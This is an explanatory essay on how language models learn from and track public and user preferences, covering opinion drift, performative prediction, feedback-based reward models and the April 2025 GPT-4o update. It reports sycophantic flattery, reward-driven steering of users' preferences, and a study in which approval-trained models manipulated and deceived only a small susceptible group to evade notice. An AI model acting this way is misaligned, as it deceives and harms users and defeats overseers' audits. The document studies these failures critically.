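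A model can sometimes avoid choosing a side on a contested question. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways to do this, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The model can set out the range of views people hold. It can argue from whichever viewpoint the user specifies, such as that of someone with limited mobility. Or it can give each view as often as it occurs in the population.

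The first approach suits a student writing an essay, though it makes answers longer. The third helps researchers who use models to simulate opinion surveys, but it would be a strange way to give advice, because each user would receive one view at random. Researchers have tested the first approach less than the others. Of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria, only four examined whether a model covers the range of views, and none did so separately for different countries or social groups.

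### A model for each person

A developer could go further and adapt the model to each user. This works well for the students, because an assistant that knows a student's family income can mention the grant only to those who qualify. No student has to lose out, and the developer doesn't need a voting rule. In PRISM's survey, 12% of people asked for some kind of customisation, while about 1% objected to it. The 12% includes people who only wanted a model to behave differently in different settings, such as professional and casual ones, and the researchers had invited them to mention such differences.

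Many users want different things that a developer could provide separately. If one user wants warmth and another wants brevity, each can have it without affecting the other. Such preferences conflict only when the developer insists on a single model for everyone, and without that constraint there is little need to argue about how to pool ratings.

Personalisation works less well when an answer reaches other people. A user who enjoys scathing restaurant reviews would get more of them from a personalised model, which would harm restaurant staff who never used it. The participant who took accurate vaccine advice for propaganda might get answers he liked better but that put his neighbours at risk. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

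Some answers also have to be the same for everyone. A city that puts an assistant on its website needs one account of who is entitled to housing benefit. A company has to decide whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and if the model explains it to some users, everyone else is exposed to the risk. PRISM's participants who raised the subject of guardrails divided 65 to 23, and personal settings cannot satisfy both sides when the danger falls on third parties.

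Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a compromise that Kirk and others have proposed, "personalisation within bounds", in which users adapt a model as they like within rules that a community has set. People then have far fewer questions to settle together, but the remaining questions, about harm and free speech, are the ones on which they disagree most. The bounds also apply to users who voted against them and to people who never had a vote.

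## How do public interests change, and why does a fixed measurement fall behind?

A community that votes on what an AI model may do votes at a particular time, and a developer's ratings also date from a particular time. The model then stays in use for months or years. Even if users go on asking for exactly the same things, four other things can change in the meantime:

- People can change their minds. Diners who once enjoyed scathing reviews may come to think it unfair to name a waiter in one.
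- The model can affect different people. A restaurant that nobody reviews has little to do with AI assistants until agents start booking its tables.
- New issues can arise. Before assistants could make phone calls, raters had no reason to consider whether an assistant should tell a restaurant that it is a machine.
- Words can come to cover different things. A rater who once took "harmful" to mean slurs and bomb recipes may now include replies that make a lonely user dependent on a chatbot.

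These changes need different remedies. A developer that knows its model now affects different people can give some old ratings more weight, but that won't help with an issue no rater has considered. A change in what a word covers is the hardest to notice, because a developer may ask the same question again and get the same percentage from people who now mean something else by the word.

### Austin's police budget in 2020

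In Austin, Texas, public opinion changed a great deal while researchers were measuring it, which rarely happens. On 1 May 2020, the city opened a website where residents could say how it should divide its main budget of about $1.1 billion. They could move money between 11 services in steps of $250,000, but couldn't cut any service by more than 5% or change the total. On 25 May, police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. Responses to the website rose from fewer than 100 a day to more than 1,000.

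Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, compared three periods. Their team had designed the website with the city.

| | 1–29 May | 29 May–6 June | 6–30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to cut the police budget | 43% | 93% | 87% |
| Wanted to raise it | 23% | 3% | 6% |
| Wanted to cut it, adjusted for age | 49% | 87% | 84% |
| Respondents aged 18 to 24 | 3% | 30% | 17% |
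| Respondents who rented their home | 36% | 66% | 52% |

The researchers combined the responses from before the protests into a single budget, which was identical to the one the city had proposed. The responses from June produced a budget with $13 million less for the police, a cut of about 3%. If the city had closed the website after three weeks, it could have reported that residents were content with its plans.

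The respondents became much younger, so support for a cut could have risen even if few residents had changed their minds. To test this, Gelauff and Goel reweighted each period to match the city's mix of ages. Support still rose by 38 points, compared with about 50 before the adjustment, so the change in ages explains roughly a quarter of the shift. Reweighting by home ownership or by race and ethnicity also left large shifts.

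Reweighting by age can't rule out that angry 25-year-olds had replaced calm ones among the respondents. The researchers therefore asked volunteers in 2021 whether their view of the right size for the police force had changed in the past one or two years. Of the 196 who answered, 40% had come to want a smaller force, 25% had come to want a larger one, and 34% hadn't changed their view. This supports a real change of opinion, although people often misremember their past views, and so few volunteers can't represent a city. An average would hide much of the change, because about two thirds said their views had shifted, but in opposite directions, leaving a net shift of only 15 points toward a smaller force.

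Evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Austin ran a similar survey in 2021, and its respondents resembled those from before the protests. About 45% wanted to cut the police budget, almost the same as in early May 2020. Gelauff and Goel still see a lasting shift, because 33% now wanted a significant cut, up from 12%. But the city had since reduced the police budget and moved part of it under another heading, and the survey no longer required residents to balance the total. A resident who wanted a smaller budget in 2020, and got it, might well have answered "no change" in 2021. Because both the question and the budget had changed, comparing the two surveys can't show how far opinion moved.

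### Separating a change of mind from a change of sample

Anyone who repeats a survey about AI has the same problem. Suppose that in 2025, 45% of respondents want assistants to remember past conversations, and that in 2026, 51% do. In both years, 60% of people under 40 want this and 30% of older people do. Half of the first sample is under 40, compared with 70% of the second:

2025: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

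2026: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

Nobody has changed their mind. If the second sample is younger only because the developer recruited it through a different website, the 6 points are an error, and reweighting should remove them. But if the assistant's users have become younger, the 6 points are a real change in what its users want, and reweighting to the old mix of ages would hide it. The developer therefore has to specify whose preferences it is measuring before choosing a correction. Wu and Bodhwani add that the meaning of a demographic label can shift between surveys, so matching people by label isn't a complete safeguard.

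The best protection is to ask the same people the same question again. Gelauff and Goel recommend this for Austin, with a panel of residents whom researchers would follow for several years. But a panel leaves out anyone who arrives later, so a developer would also need fresh samples. If the developer has to change the wording, it can ask half of the respondents the old question and the other half the new one. If 45% say yes to the old wording and 52% to the new one in the same month, the wording accounts for about 7 points.

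### How the error grows

Suppose that opinion on some question moves steadily in one direction, by d percentage points a year. A developer measures it, releases a model L years later and replaces that model after another T years. The measurement is then wrong by

d × L at release

d × (L + T) at replacement

With d = 6, L = 0.5 and T = 1, the error grows from 3 points to 9 while the model is in service.

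A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, just as it doesn't reduce a shift caused by wording. Surveying 100,000 people instead of 1,000 cuts the margin of error from about 3 points to 0.3, but either measurement will be off by 9 points when the developer retires the model. The larger survey may even mislead more, because its narrow margin suggests a precision it has lost by the release date.

Faster releases and replacements reduce the error. If the developer halves both L and T, the error ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 points. Reusing old data increases the error. For a question on which opinion moves 6 points a year, Anthropic's ratings from 2022 would have been off by about 12 points when researchers trained reward models on them in 2024.

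The formula assumes steady drift, which a developer could correct for. If it knew that opinion was rising by 6 points every year, it could add the missing points. Suppose instead that opinion typically moves by 6 points a year but is as likely to fall as to rise. The typical error is then 6 × √(L + T), which grows from about 4 points at release to about 7 at replacement. This is less than the 9 points under steady drift, but the developer can't correct it in advance because it doesn't know the direction.

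Public opinion can also change quickly. In Austin, support for police cuts rose by about 50 points within days, then fell by 6. A measurement from the week before would have understated support for as long as the new opinion lasted, and one from the peak would have overstated later support.

For many questions, d is probably close to zero. Nobody in PRISM objected to a truthful model, so there is little reason to expect demand for truthfulness to change by 6 points a year. Old ratings of whether a model adds up a bill correctly may stay useful for a long time. The risk that ratings become outdated is greatest for contested questions and new uses, where people are still forming a view.

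A reward model treats preferences as fixed. Lambert and colleagues trace this to the engineering problems for which researchers developed reinforcement learning. A reward function gives the same score whenever the same action occurs in the same situation. That is reasonable for the energy a machine uses, but not for preferences. A rater's preferences may drift even during a long series of comparisons, yet training treats those comparisons as independent.

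### When the model changes what the developer measures

Measuring more often should work when opinion changes for reasons unrelated to the model, as it did in Austin, but it may fail when the model itself is changing opinion.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later checks its records, its prediction looks better than it was.

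In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ)

The loss, ℓ, measures the error on a single case. In ordinary machine learning, the cases stay the same whichever model the developer picks. Here, a new model changes both the predictions and the cases.

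Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They fit the best new model to the data people produced under the last one, release the new model and repeat. Retraining stops changing the model once the one in use is already the best fit for the data people produce under it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

Suppose that 40% of people who have never used an assistant would want one to agree with them, and that using an assistant leads another 5% of people to want agreement for every 10 percentage points in its rate of agreement. Every year, the developer surveys its users and sets the rate to the share who want agreement. The first assistant agrees 40% of the time, after which 60% of users want agreement. Later versions agree 60%, 70% and then 75% of the time, and the rate approaches 80%.

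At 80%, the assistant matches the survey perfectly, and every later survey confirms the match. The surveys can't show that half of the users who want agreement want it only because of the assistant.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε is the most the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change as the parameters or data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, the loss is squared error, ε is 0.5, and γ and β are equal. The distance to 80% therefore halves every year, from 40 points to 20, 10 and 5.

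If people react more strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app predicts the chance of a jam on a certain road, and drivers avoid the road whenever the prediction is at least one half. If the app predicts 1, the road empties. The developer retrains on data from the empty road, the prediction drops to 0, and drivers fill the road again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

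### Why a stable result need not be a good one

A stable model is the best one for the data that people produce while using it. But people might produce different data while using another model, and that model might make fewer errors on it. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest performative risk performatively optimal. They show that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. Otherwise the gap can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and an example where retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. There can also be several stable models, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, so the result of retraining may depend on which model the developer started with.

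Even the optimal model can be bad for people, because the theory counts errors and not welfare. In the example of the agreeable assistant, count each user as 1 if she wants agreement and 0 if she doesn't, and take the squared difference from the assistant's rate of agreement, a. The average error works out at

0.4 − 0.3a

At the stable rate of 80%, the error is 0.16. The error is lowest, at 0.10, when the assistant always agrees, because 90% of users then want agreement and only 10% are disappointed. The developer would therefore minimize the error by making its users' preferences as alike as possible.

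It is still uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they simulated how borrowers react. Their guarantee also requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which large neural networks generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters, but a developer would still need to know how strongly people react. The example also assumes that a flattering conversation makes people want more flattery, which the experiments on flattery didn't measure.

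The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the developer releases it, which excludes the effects of events such as the killing of George Floyd. In practice, events and the model can change opinion at the same time, and a survey of users mixes the two effects. To separate them, a developer could also survey people who don't use its assistant, or assign some people no chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their three-week experiment.

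### Which version of a person should count?

Even if the developer could measure exactly what people want and how its model changes them, it would still have to decide which of their preferences to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can keep to her original plan or respect what she wants now.

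Training can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her health worries works better than reminding her to eat vegetables. Alice then ends up content with her fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self.

Carroll and colleagues give each state of mind its own reward function. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change it. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to the reward functions of every state of mind the person could reach.

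In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him puts it 100 points ahead after three steps. They also prove more generally that when one action permanently changes a person, the change always produces a higher total over a long enough period if the person's average score afterwards is higher than it could have been without it.

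Relying on Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if the developer measures his preferences when he is already a believer, the system is rewarded for keeping him one and for winning him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, since a believer will say that he wants to stay one.

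A system that serves someone's original preferences can also change him in a way he later hates. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

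| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| The person's at the start | Old preferences become locked in |
| What the person would have thought without the system | The system can't help people to improve on those views, and may still influence them badly |
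| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's at the next moment only | The system is less capable, and clickbait can still pay |
| One version of the person that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version's, compared with having no system | Doing nothing may be the only choice that passes |

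In their view, standard RLHF resembles judging at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model can therefore gain by flattering raters, sounding authoritative, or hiding information. RLHF also optimizes only one step ahead, which removes the reward for a long campaign of persuasion but not for one persuasive answer.

These toy examples use invented numbers, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

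They suggest that the same model could describe a society whose values change, with the public's combined preferences replacing one person's. The comparison with Alice is weaker here. Alice made her own plan and asked the assistant to hold her to it. Last year's public can't bind this year's in that way, because this year's includes people who had no part in the earlier decision. That seems a good reason to give the later public more say, unless the AI model has changed public opinion in ways that people would have rejected beforehand.

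### The case for fixed standards

A developer might conclude that it should write fixed rules, because they are predictable. If a rule forbids assistants from publishing unproven accusations against named staff, a restaurant can rely on it next year as well as this year.

Fixed rules are also harder to manipulate. Roughly four out of five responses to Austin's 2020 survey came in the nine days from 29 May, and more than three quarters of the respondents in that period were under 35. Gelauff and Goel found no sign of fraud. Still, if an assistant automatically followed the latest responses, any group that could get enough supporters to respond could change the assistant's behaviour.

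It is safer for a developer to fix a limit on what the system may do than to fix its goal. Bob and Derek show that a system can gain by steering people even when it serves preferences that never change. A limit applies whether or not the system would gain by steering people. For instance, a developer could forbid its assistant from deceiving users about their health, whatever Alice wants at the time.

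The most serious argument against having assistants follow public opinion from week to week concerns rights. Majorities can properly decide a police budget, and a city can reverse a cut, as Austin mostly did in 2021 after Texas passed a law penalising cities that made such cuts. But suppose that after a terrorist attack, 93% of respondents wanted assistants to help identify members of a religious minority. An assistant that followed weekly opinion would comply, and the people it exposed could not undo the damage when opinion changed back. Many countries make constitutional rights harder to change than ordinary laws for this reason.

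Fixed standards also preserve their authors' mistakes, and someone who joins the public later may live under a rule that nobody would write today. A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. "Do not produce harmful content" could refer to the harms its authors had in mind, or to whatever people regard as harmful when the model answers. Under the second reading, the model's behaviour should change along with opinion.

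A reasonable compromise would fix a few limits that protect people from serious harm and let the rest change slowly. A developer might act on a shift in opinion only if a second survey, six months later, confirms it. In the earlier example, waiting for the second survey raises L from half a year to a year, so the error starts at 6 points and grows to 12, instead of growing from 3 to 9. The extra delay hardly seems worthwhile for an assistant's tone, but it may be for a rule about exposing people's private lives, where it could keep a brief panic from changing the rule.

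### Reward Reports

When a developer changes any of its rules, other people need to know what it changed and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report, which describes what a system optimises, what its designers expect to happen and how they will check whether it does. The designers update the report for as long as the system is in use.

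Developers publish model cards, which describe a model at the time of its release. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card with every version would not be enough. A series of updates can have effects that a description of any one version misses. Model cards also don't record why designers chose a method or what evidence would prove them wrong. A service can look the same from outside while the developer changes the model behind it.

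*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a Reward Report as a form with six sections. In one, designers list their measures of performance and how the system might fail. In another, they name the outside organisations and groups the system will deal with and explain how it will remain accountable to them. Others cover how designers process data, turn user feedback into measures of performance and use that feedback to adjust the system. Gilbert and colleagues filled in examples for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, and for systems that play games, recommend films and control traffic. Lambert and colleagues recommend Reward Reports for RLHF as a way to refine training goals while a model is in use.

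A report could have exposed the problem with the agreeable assistant. Before the first release, the developer would have written that 40% of people wanted agreement, that it expected this share to stay about the same, and that a large rise would suggest the assistant was changing its users. When the next survey showed 60%, the developer would have had to explain the difference instead of raising the assistant's rate of agreement to match. Without the written expectation, the rise would look like an ordinary change in what users want.

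The developer could not tell from the report which figure to follow, since that depends on whether the earlier or the later users should count. The report also depends on the developer recording evidence against its own product. Outsiders could check the 60% only if they could survey the users themselves. They could attribute the rise to the assistant only if someone had also kept surveying people who didn't use it.

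## Does learning from users after release close the gap?

Learning from users after release closes only part of the gap. User feedback is a good answer to the complaint that ratings come from unrealistic prompts and go out of date, because users' requests are real and new reactions arrive every day. It is a much weaker answer to the other complaints, because each reaction still comes from one person about one exchange, many people never react, and those who do mostly care whether the answer suited them.

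### How a reaction becomes training data

The simplest way to collect feedback from users is to put thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under each answer, as chatbots commonly do. ChatGPT also sometimes asks users to choose between two answers, which produces the same kind of rating that a paid rater gives. Developers can also record what people do with an answer, such as copying it. Copying suggests approval, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything.

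Developers can also learn from what users write next. If someone who asked for a restaurant review replies "make it kinder, I want to go back", the developer learns that the draft was too harsh without having to ask. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, distinguish five such reactions: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and how to fix it, pointing out an error without a fix, asking for something the answer left out, and praise. In 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with many different models, they found 101 reactions, of which only 9 were praise. They suggest that users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because a correction gets them a better answer.

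They then had a language model search all one million conversations, and it returned about 174,000 reactions. Its accuracy was modest. In the conversations they had already labelled by hand, the model flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the 101 they had found.

Estimates of how much feedback users give also depend heavily on what researchers count as feedback. Two teams studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. One counted at least 80% of users' follow-up messages as feedback, and the other counted only 18%.

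### WildFeedback: from complaints to pairs

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made training pairs from users' complaints. It started with about 149,000 WildChat conversations in which the user sent more than one message. GPT-4 checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 13% of the conversations contained at least one sign, and dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by 2.5 to 1.

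GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new answer using the summary as instructions. The researchers also told it to keep the answer safe, because some users wanted harmful things. They made 20,281 pairs, each with the new answer as the preferred one and the answer that had drawn the complaint as the rejected one. In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers.

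The researchers fine-tuned three small models on these pairs and compared them with the same models trained on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with ratings from GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical requests, training on the pairs raised the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 from 15.4% to 32.4%. Most of this gain probably came from imitating GPT-4, since training on UltraFeedback raised the rate to 30.5% without any feedback from users. The researchers claim a consistent advantage over UltraFeedback, but there are exceptions. On one measure, for instance, Alibaba's Qwen 2 scored 39.4% with WildFeedback and 40.6% with UltraFeedback.

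WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback on requests like those that had drawn complaints. Using a checklist of what the user had wanted, GPT-4 rated answers from the WildFeedback version of Meta's Llama 3 above those from the UltraFeedback version 50.8% of the time; the rest were ties and losses. However, Shi and colleagues wanted to learn what most people want, so they built this test from requests where the user's preferences resembled those of other users, and users with unusual needs hardly affect the result.

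The users also never saw the preferred answers. Their complaints were real, but GPT-4 decided what would have satisfied them.

### WildReward: from reactions to scores

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, avoided that problem by training a reward model on reactions to single answers, without pairs. A language model sorted users' next messages in WildChat into five groups. One group was for messages that revealed nothing clear, and the researchers discarded most of it. The other four received scores:

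- 1 for rejecting the answer
- 2 for correcting an error
- 3 for engaging with the answer, for example through a relevant follow-up question
- 4 for expressing satisfaction

Before training, they counted about 12,000 unclear messages as positive because a similar message nearby in the same conversation was positive. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had objected to a refusal that the language model had classified as justified. This left about 186,000 answers, each with a score, y.

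The reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer: that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Suppose the user in fact asked a follow-up question, so that y is 3. The first two statements are then true and the third is false, and the loss is

−log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.72

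Training adjusts the model to make this loss small across all the answers. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the reward has a fixed scale from 1 to 4, so a developer can compare answers to different requests.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may have the more attractive style, WildReward picked the right answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. But on RewardBench it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama 3.1, the model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7% to 63.5%. Training with a conventional reward model raised it to 57.7%.

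To test whether more users help, the researchers built pairs of equal-sized datasets, with one in each pair drawing on ten times as many users as the other. The data from more users produced a better reward model at every size they tried. This is good evidence for collecting feedback widely. But their test has fixed right answers, so it measures how well the model learned a shared standard, not whether it represented more points of view.

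The 572 corrected refusals had a large effect, although they amount to only about 0.3% of the data. Without them, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal to an unsafe request fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. Someone therefore has to decide which complaints to overrule, and the WildReward researchers left that decision to a language model.

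Counting engagement as approval is also questionable. If a user asks whether medical advice also applies to children, WildReward may count the question in the answer's favour, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme may count it as a sign that the answer was incomplete. A lonely user who keeps a conversation going might also produce repeated favourable scores.

### Are the signals too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 20,000 WildChat answers in light of users' complaints about them, then trained small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 randomly chosen requests without seeing any feedback.

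On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, Mistral 7B scored slightly higher with the complaints than with the random requests (6.32 compared with 5.96). On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it scored much lower with the complaints (31.8 compared with 56.2). Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow explicit instructions less closely.

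Praise can mislead developers too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised a chatbot to encourage it after it agreed to help with something harmful. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would also reward those answers.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such studies underrate feedback because the language models that judge the answers miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition that limited a database command to deleting inactive users, so that it would delete every user. A small model fixed 77.9% of these errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. A stronger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it.

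With real complaints, feedback raised the stronger model's success from 70% to 89%. But when only the answer written with feedback solved the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time. The evidence from real complaints is weaker, because a language model also decided whether each problem was solved, and its decisions agreed poorly with a person's (κ = 0.24).

The two papers also measured different things. A complaint about an answer can help a model repair that answer without making the model better at other requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only repairs, so they haven't shown that training on complaints works. Their criticism of the judges may still explain part of the poor result on WildBench.

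They also found that many complaints shouldn't affect other users. A language model classified only 47.9% of real feedback as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the developer could remember this for that user but shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan.

### Who responds, and what they can say

Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with an answer. Of the satisfied users, 2% press thumbs up, and of the dissatisfied users, 10% press thumbs down. The share of thumbs that point up is

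(0.8 × 2%) / (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%) ≈ 44%

A popular answer then looks like a failure. Suppose another answer satisfies only 70% of users, but its failures annoy people less, so 2% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users respond. Its ratings are 70% thumbs up, so the developer ranks the worse answer first, and collecting more responses wouldn't correct this.

In simulations, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) found that the plain average of users' thumbs ratings misstated true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it relied on prior information about how likely people were to respond. A developer would have to get that information from another source, such as a survey of a random sample of users.

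Little is publicly known about who uses the feedback buttons. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after its release. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and sought out people who had given feedback, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

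Among the 152 people who had written comments, expressing social or ethical concerns was the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT or report a fault. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this partly to the interface, which collected each person's view separately and didn't let users discuss an answer with one another or revise feedback after sending it. Only 11% of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI.

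Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that feedback forms still have many of these limits. They inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. Forms that listed problems to choose from always included the quality of the answer, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Few products let users comment on a whole conversation, so a user who thinks a month of chats has made him more isolated would have trouble reporting it. Most of the products they examined closely didn't explain what would happen to the feedback.

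The researchers, some of whom work at eBay, also watched 13 eBay users try a new form. Some of the users asked to report a serious harm skipped the thumbs, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for a reporting link in the menus. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a low number of thumbs down may not mean few people noticed harm.

All of these forms are for users. As Cooper and Zafiroglu note, people have to prompt ChatGPT before they can rate an answer. The waiter in the restaurant example can't open the conversation that produced the scathing review, and he may not know a model wrote it. He could open an account and ask for another review, but he would be rating a different answer.

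### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback seems to have made a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

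A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs score the flattering answer 2 points higher. With 90% of the weight on the main reward, the honest answer leads by

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

If thumbs ratings get 40% of the weight, the lead becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and training favours flattery even though the main reward hasn't changed.

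OpenAI wrote that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the shift toward flattery, and that memory of past conversations had made it worse in some cases. The episode is consistent with the conjecture that users reward flattery more than independent raters do, but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update, and none of them specifically checked for flattery. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval therefore contributed to both the model's training and the decision to release it.

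After two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. So feedback after release also helped reveal the problem, once OpenAI's staff interpreted it instead of simply training the model to get better feedback.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and let more volunteers try models early. Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This new weighting should help when people enjoy an answer and regret it a week later, but it carries the same risk as rewarding Alice's assistant for her future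 satisfaction. OpenAI also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default.

### When approval rewards manipulation

The flattery in the GPT-4o update was fairly easy to notice because so many users encountered it. Training on approval could also produce behaviour that affects very few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models manipulated those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

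Suppose most people would give a thumbs down to an assistant that encouraged a reckless plan, while a few would give it a thumbs up. An assistant that encouraged everyone would lose approval overall, but one that encouraged only those few and gave everyone else sensible advice would get approval from both groups. The reward doesn't distinguish this behavior from adapting to users' legitimate preferences.

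Average ratings would hardly reveal the problem, and a small audit could easily miss it, just as a small panel of raters can include no one from a small group. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens with real people.

A developer can reduce the risk by using reactions to find errors instead of treating approval as the goal. If a user writes that a command would delete the wrong records, an engineer can check whether that is true and add a test for it. A thumbs up for advice about a quarrel gives the engineer nothing similar to check. In Coyne's terms, users' reactions concern real and recent requests and can be evidence of how well an answer served the person who asked, but they don't give the developer authority to decide how its model should treat anyone else.

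## Can organised public input supply what individual ratings lack?

Some developers have asked groups of people how a model should behave, instead of inferring it from ratings of single answers. This could supply something that better raters can't, because a person judging a rule, such as "never accuse named staff of theft without evidence", can consider the staff as well as the user, and what happens when millions of answers follow the rule. But a rule is more abstract than an answer, and most people know little about the system it would govern. Long before AI, writers argued over whether the public can judge such matters.

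### Lippmann and Dewey

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had worked as a propagandist in the First World War, thought the public mostly couldn't give useful input. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that democratic theory requires citizens to form a worthwhile opinion on every question facing a self-governing community, which nobody, including him, has time to do. He thought mass newspapers and radio made things worse, because people with more information than they can absorb are easy to manipulate. He wanted experts to govern. The public could support or oppose them through votes, strikes and boycotts, and insist that there be rules, but shouldn't try to write them.

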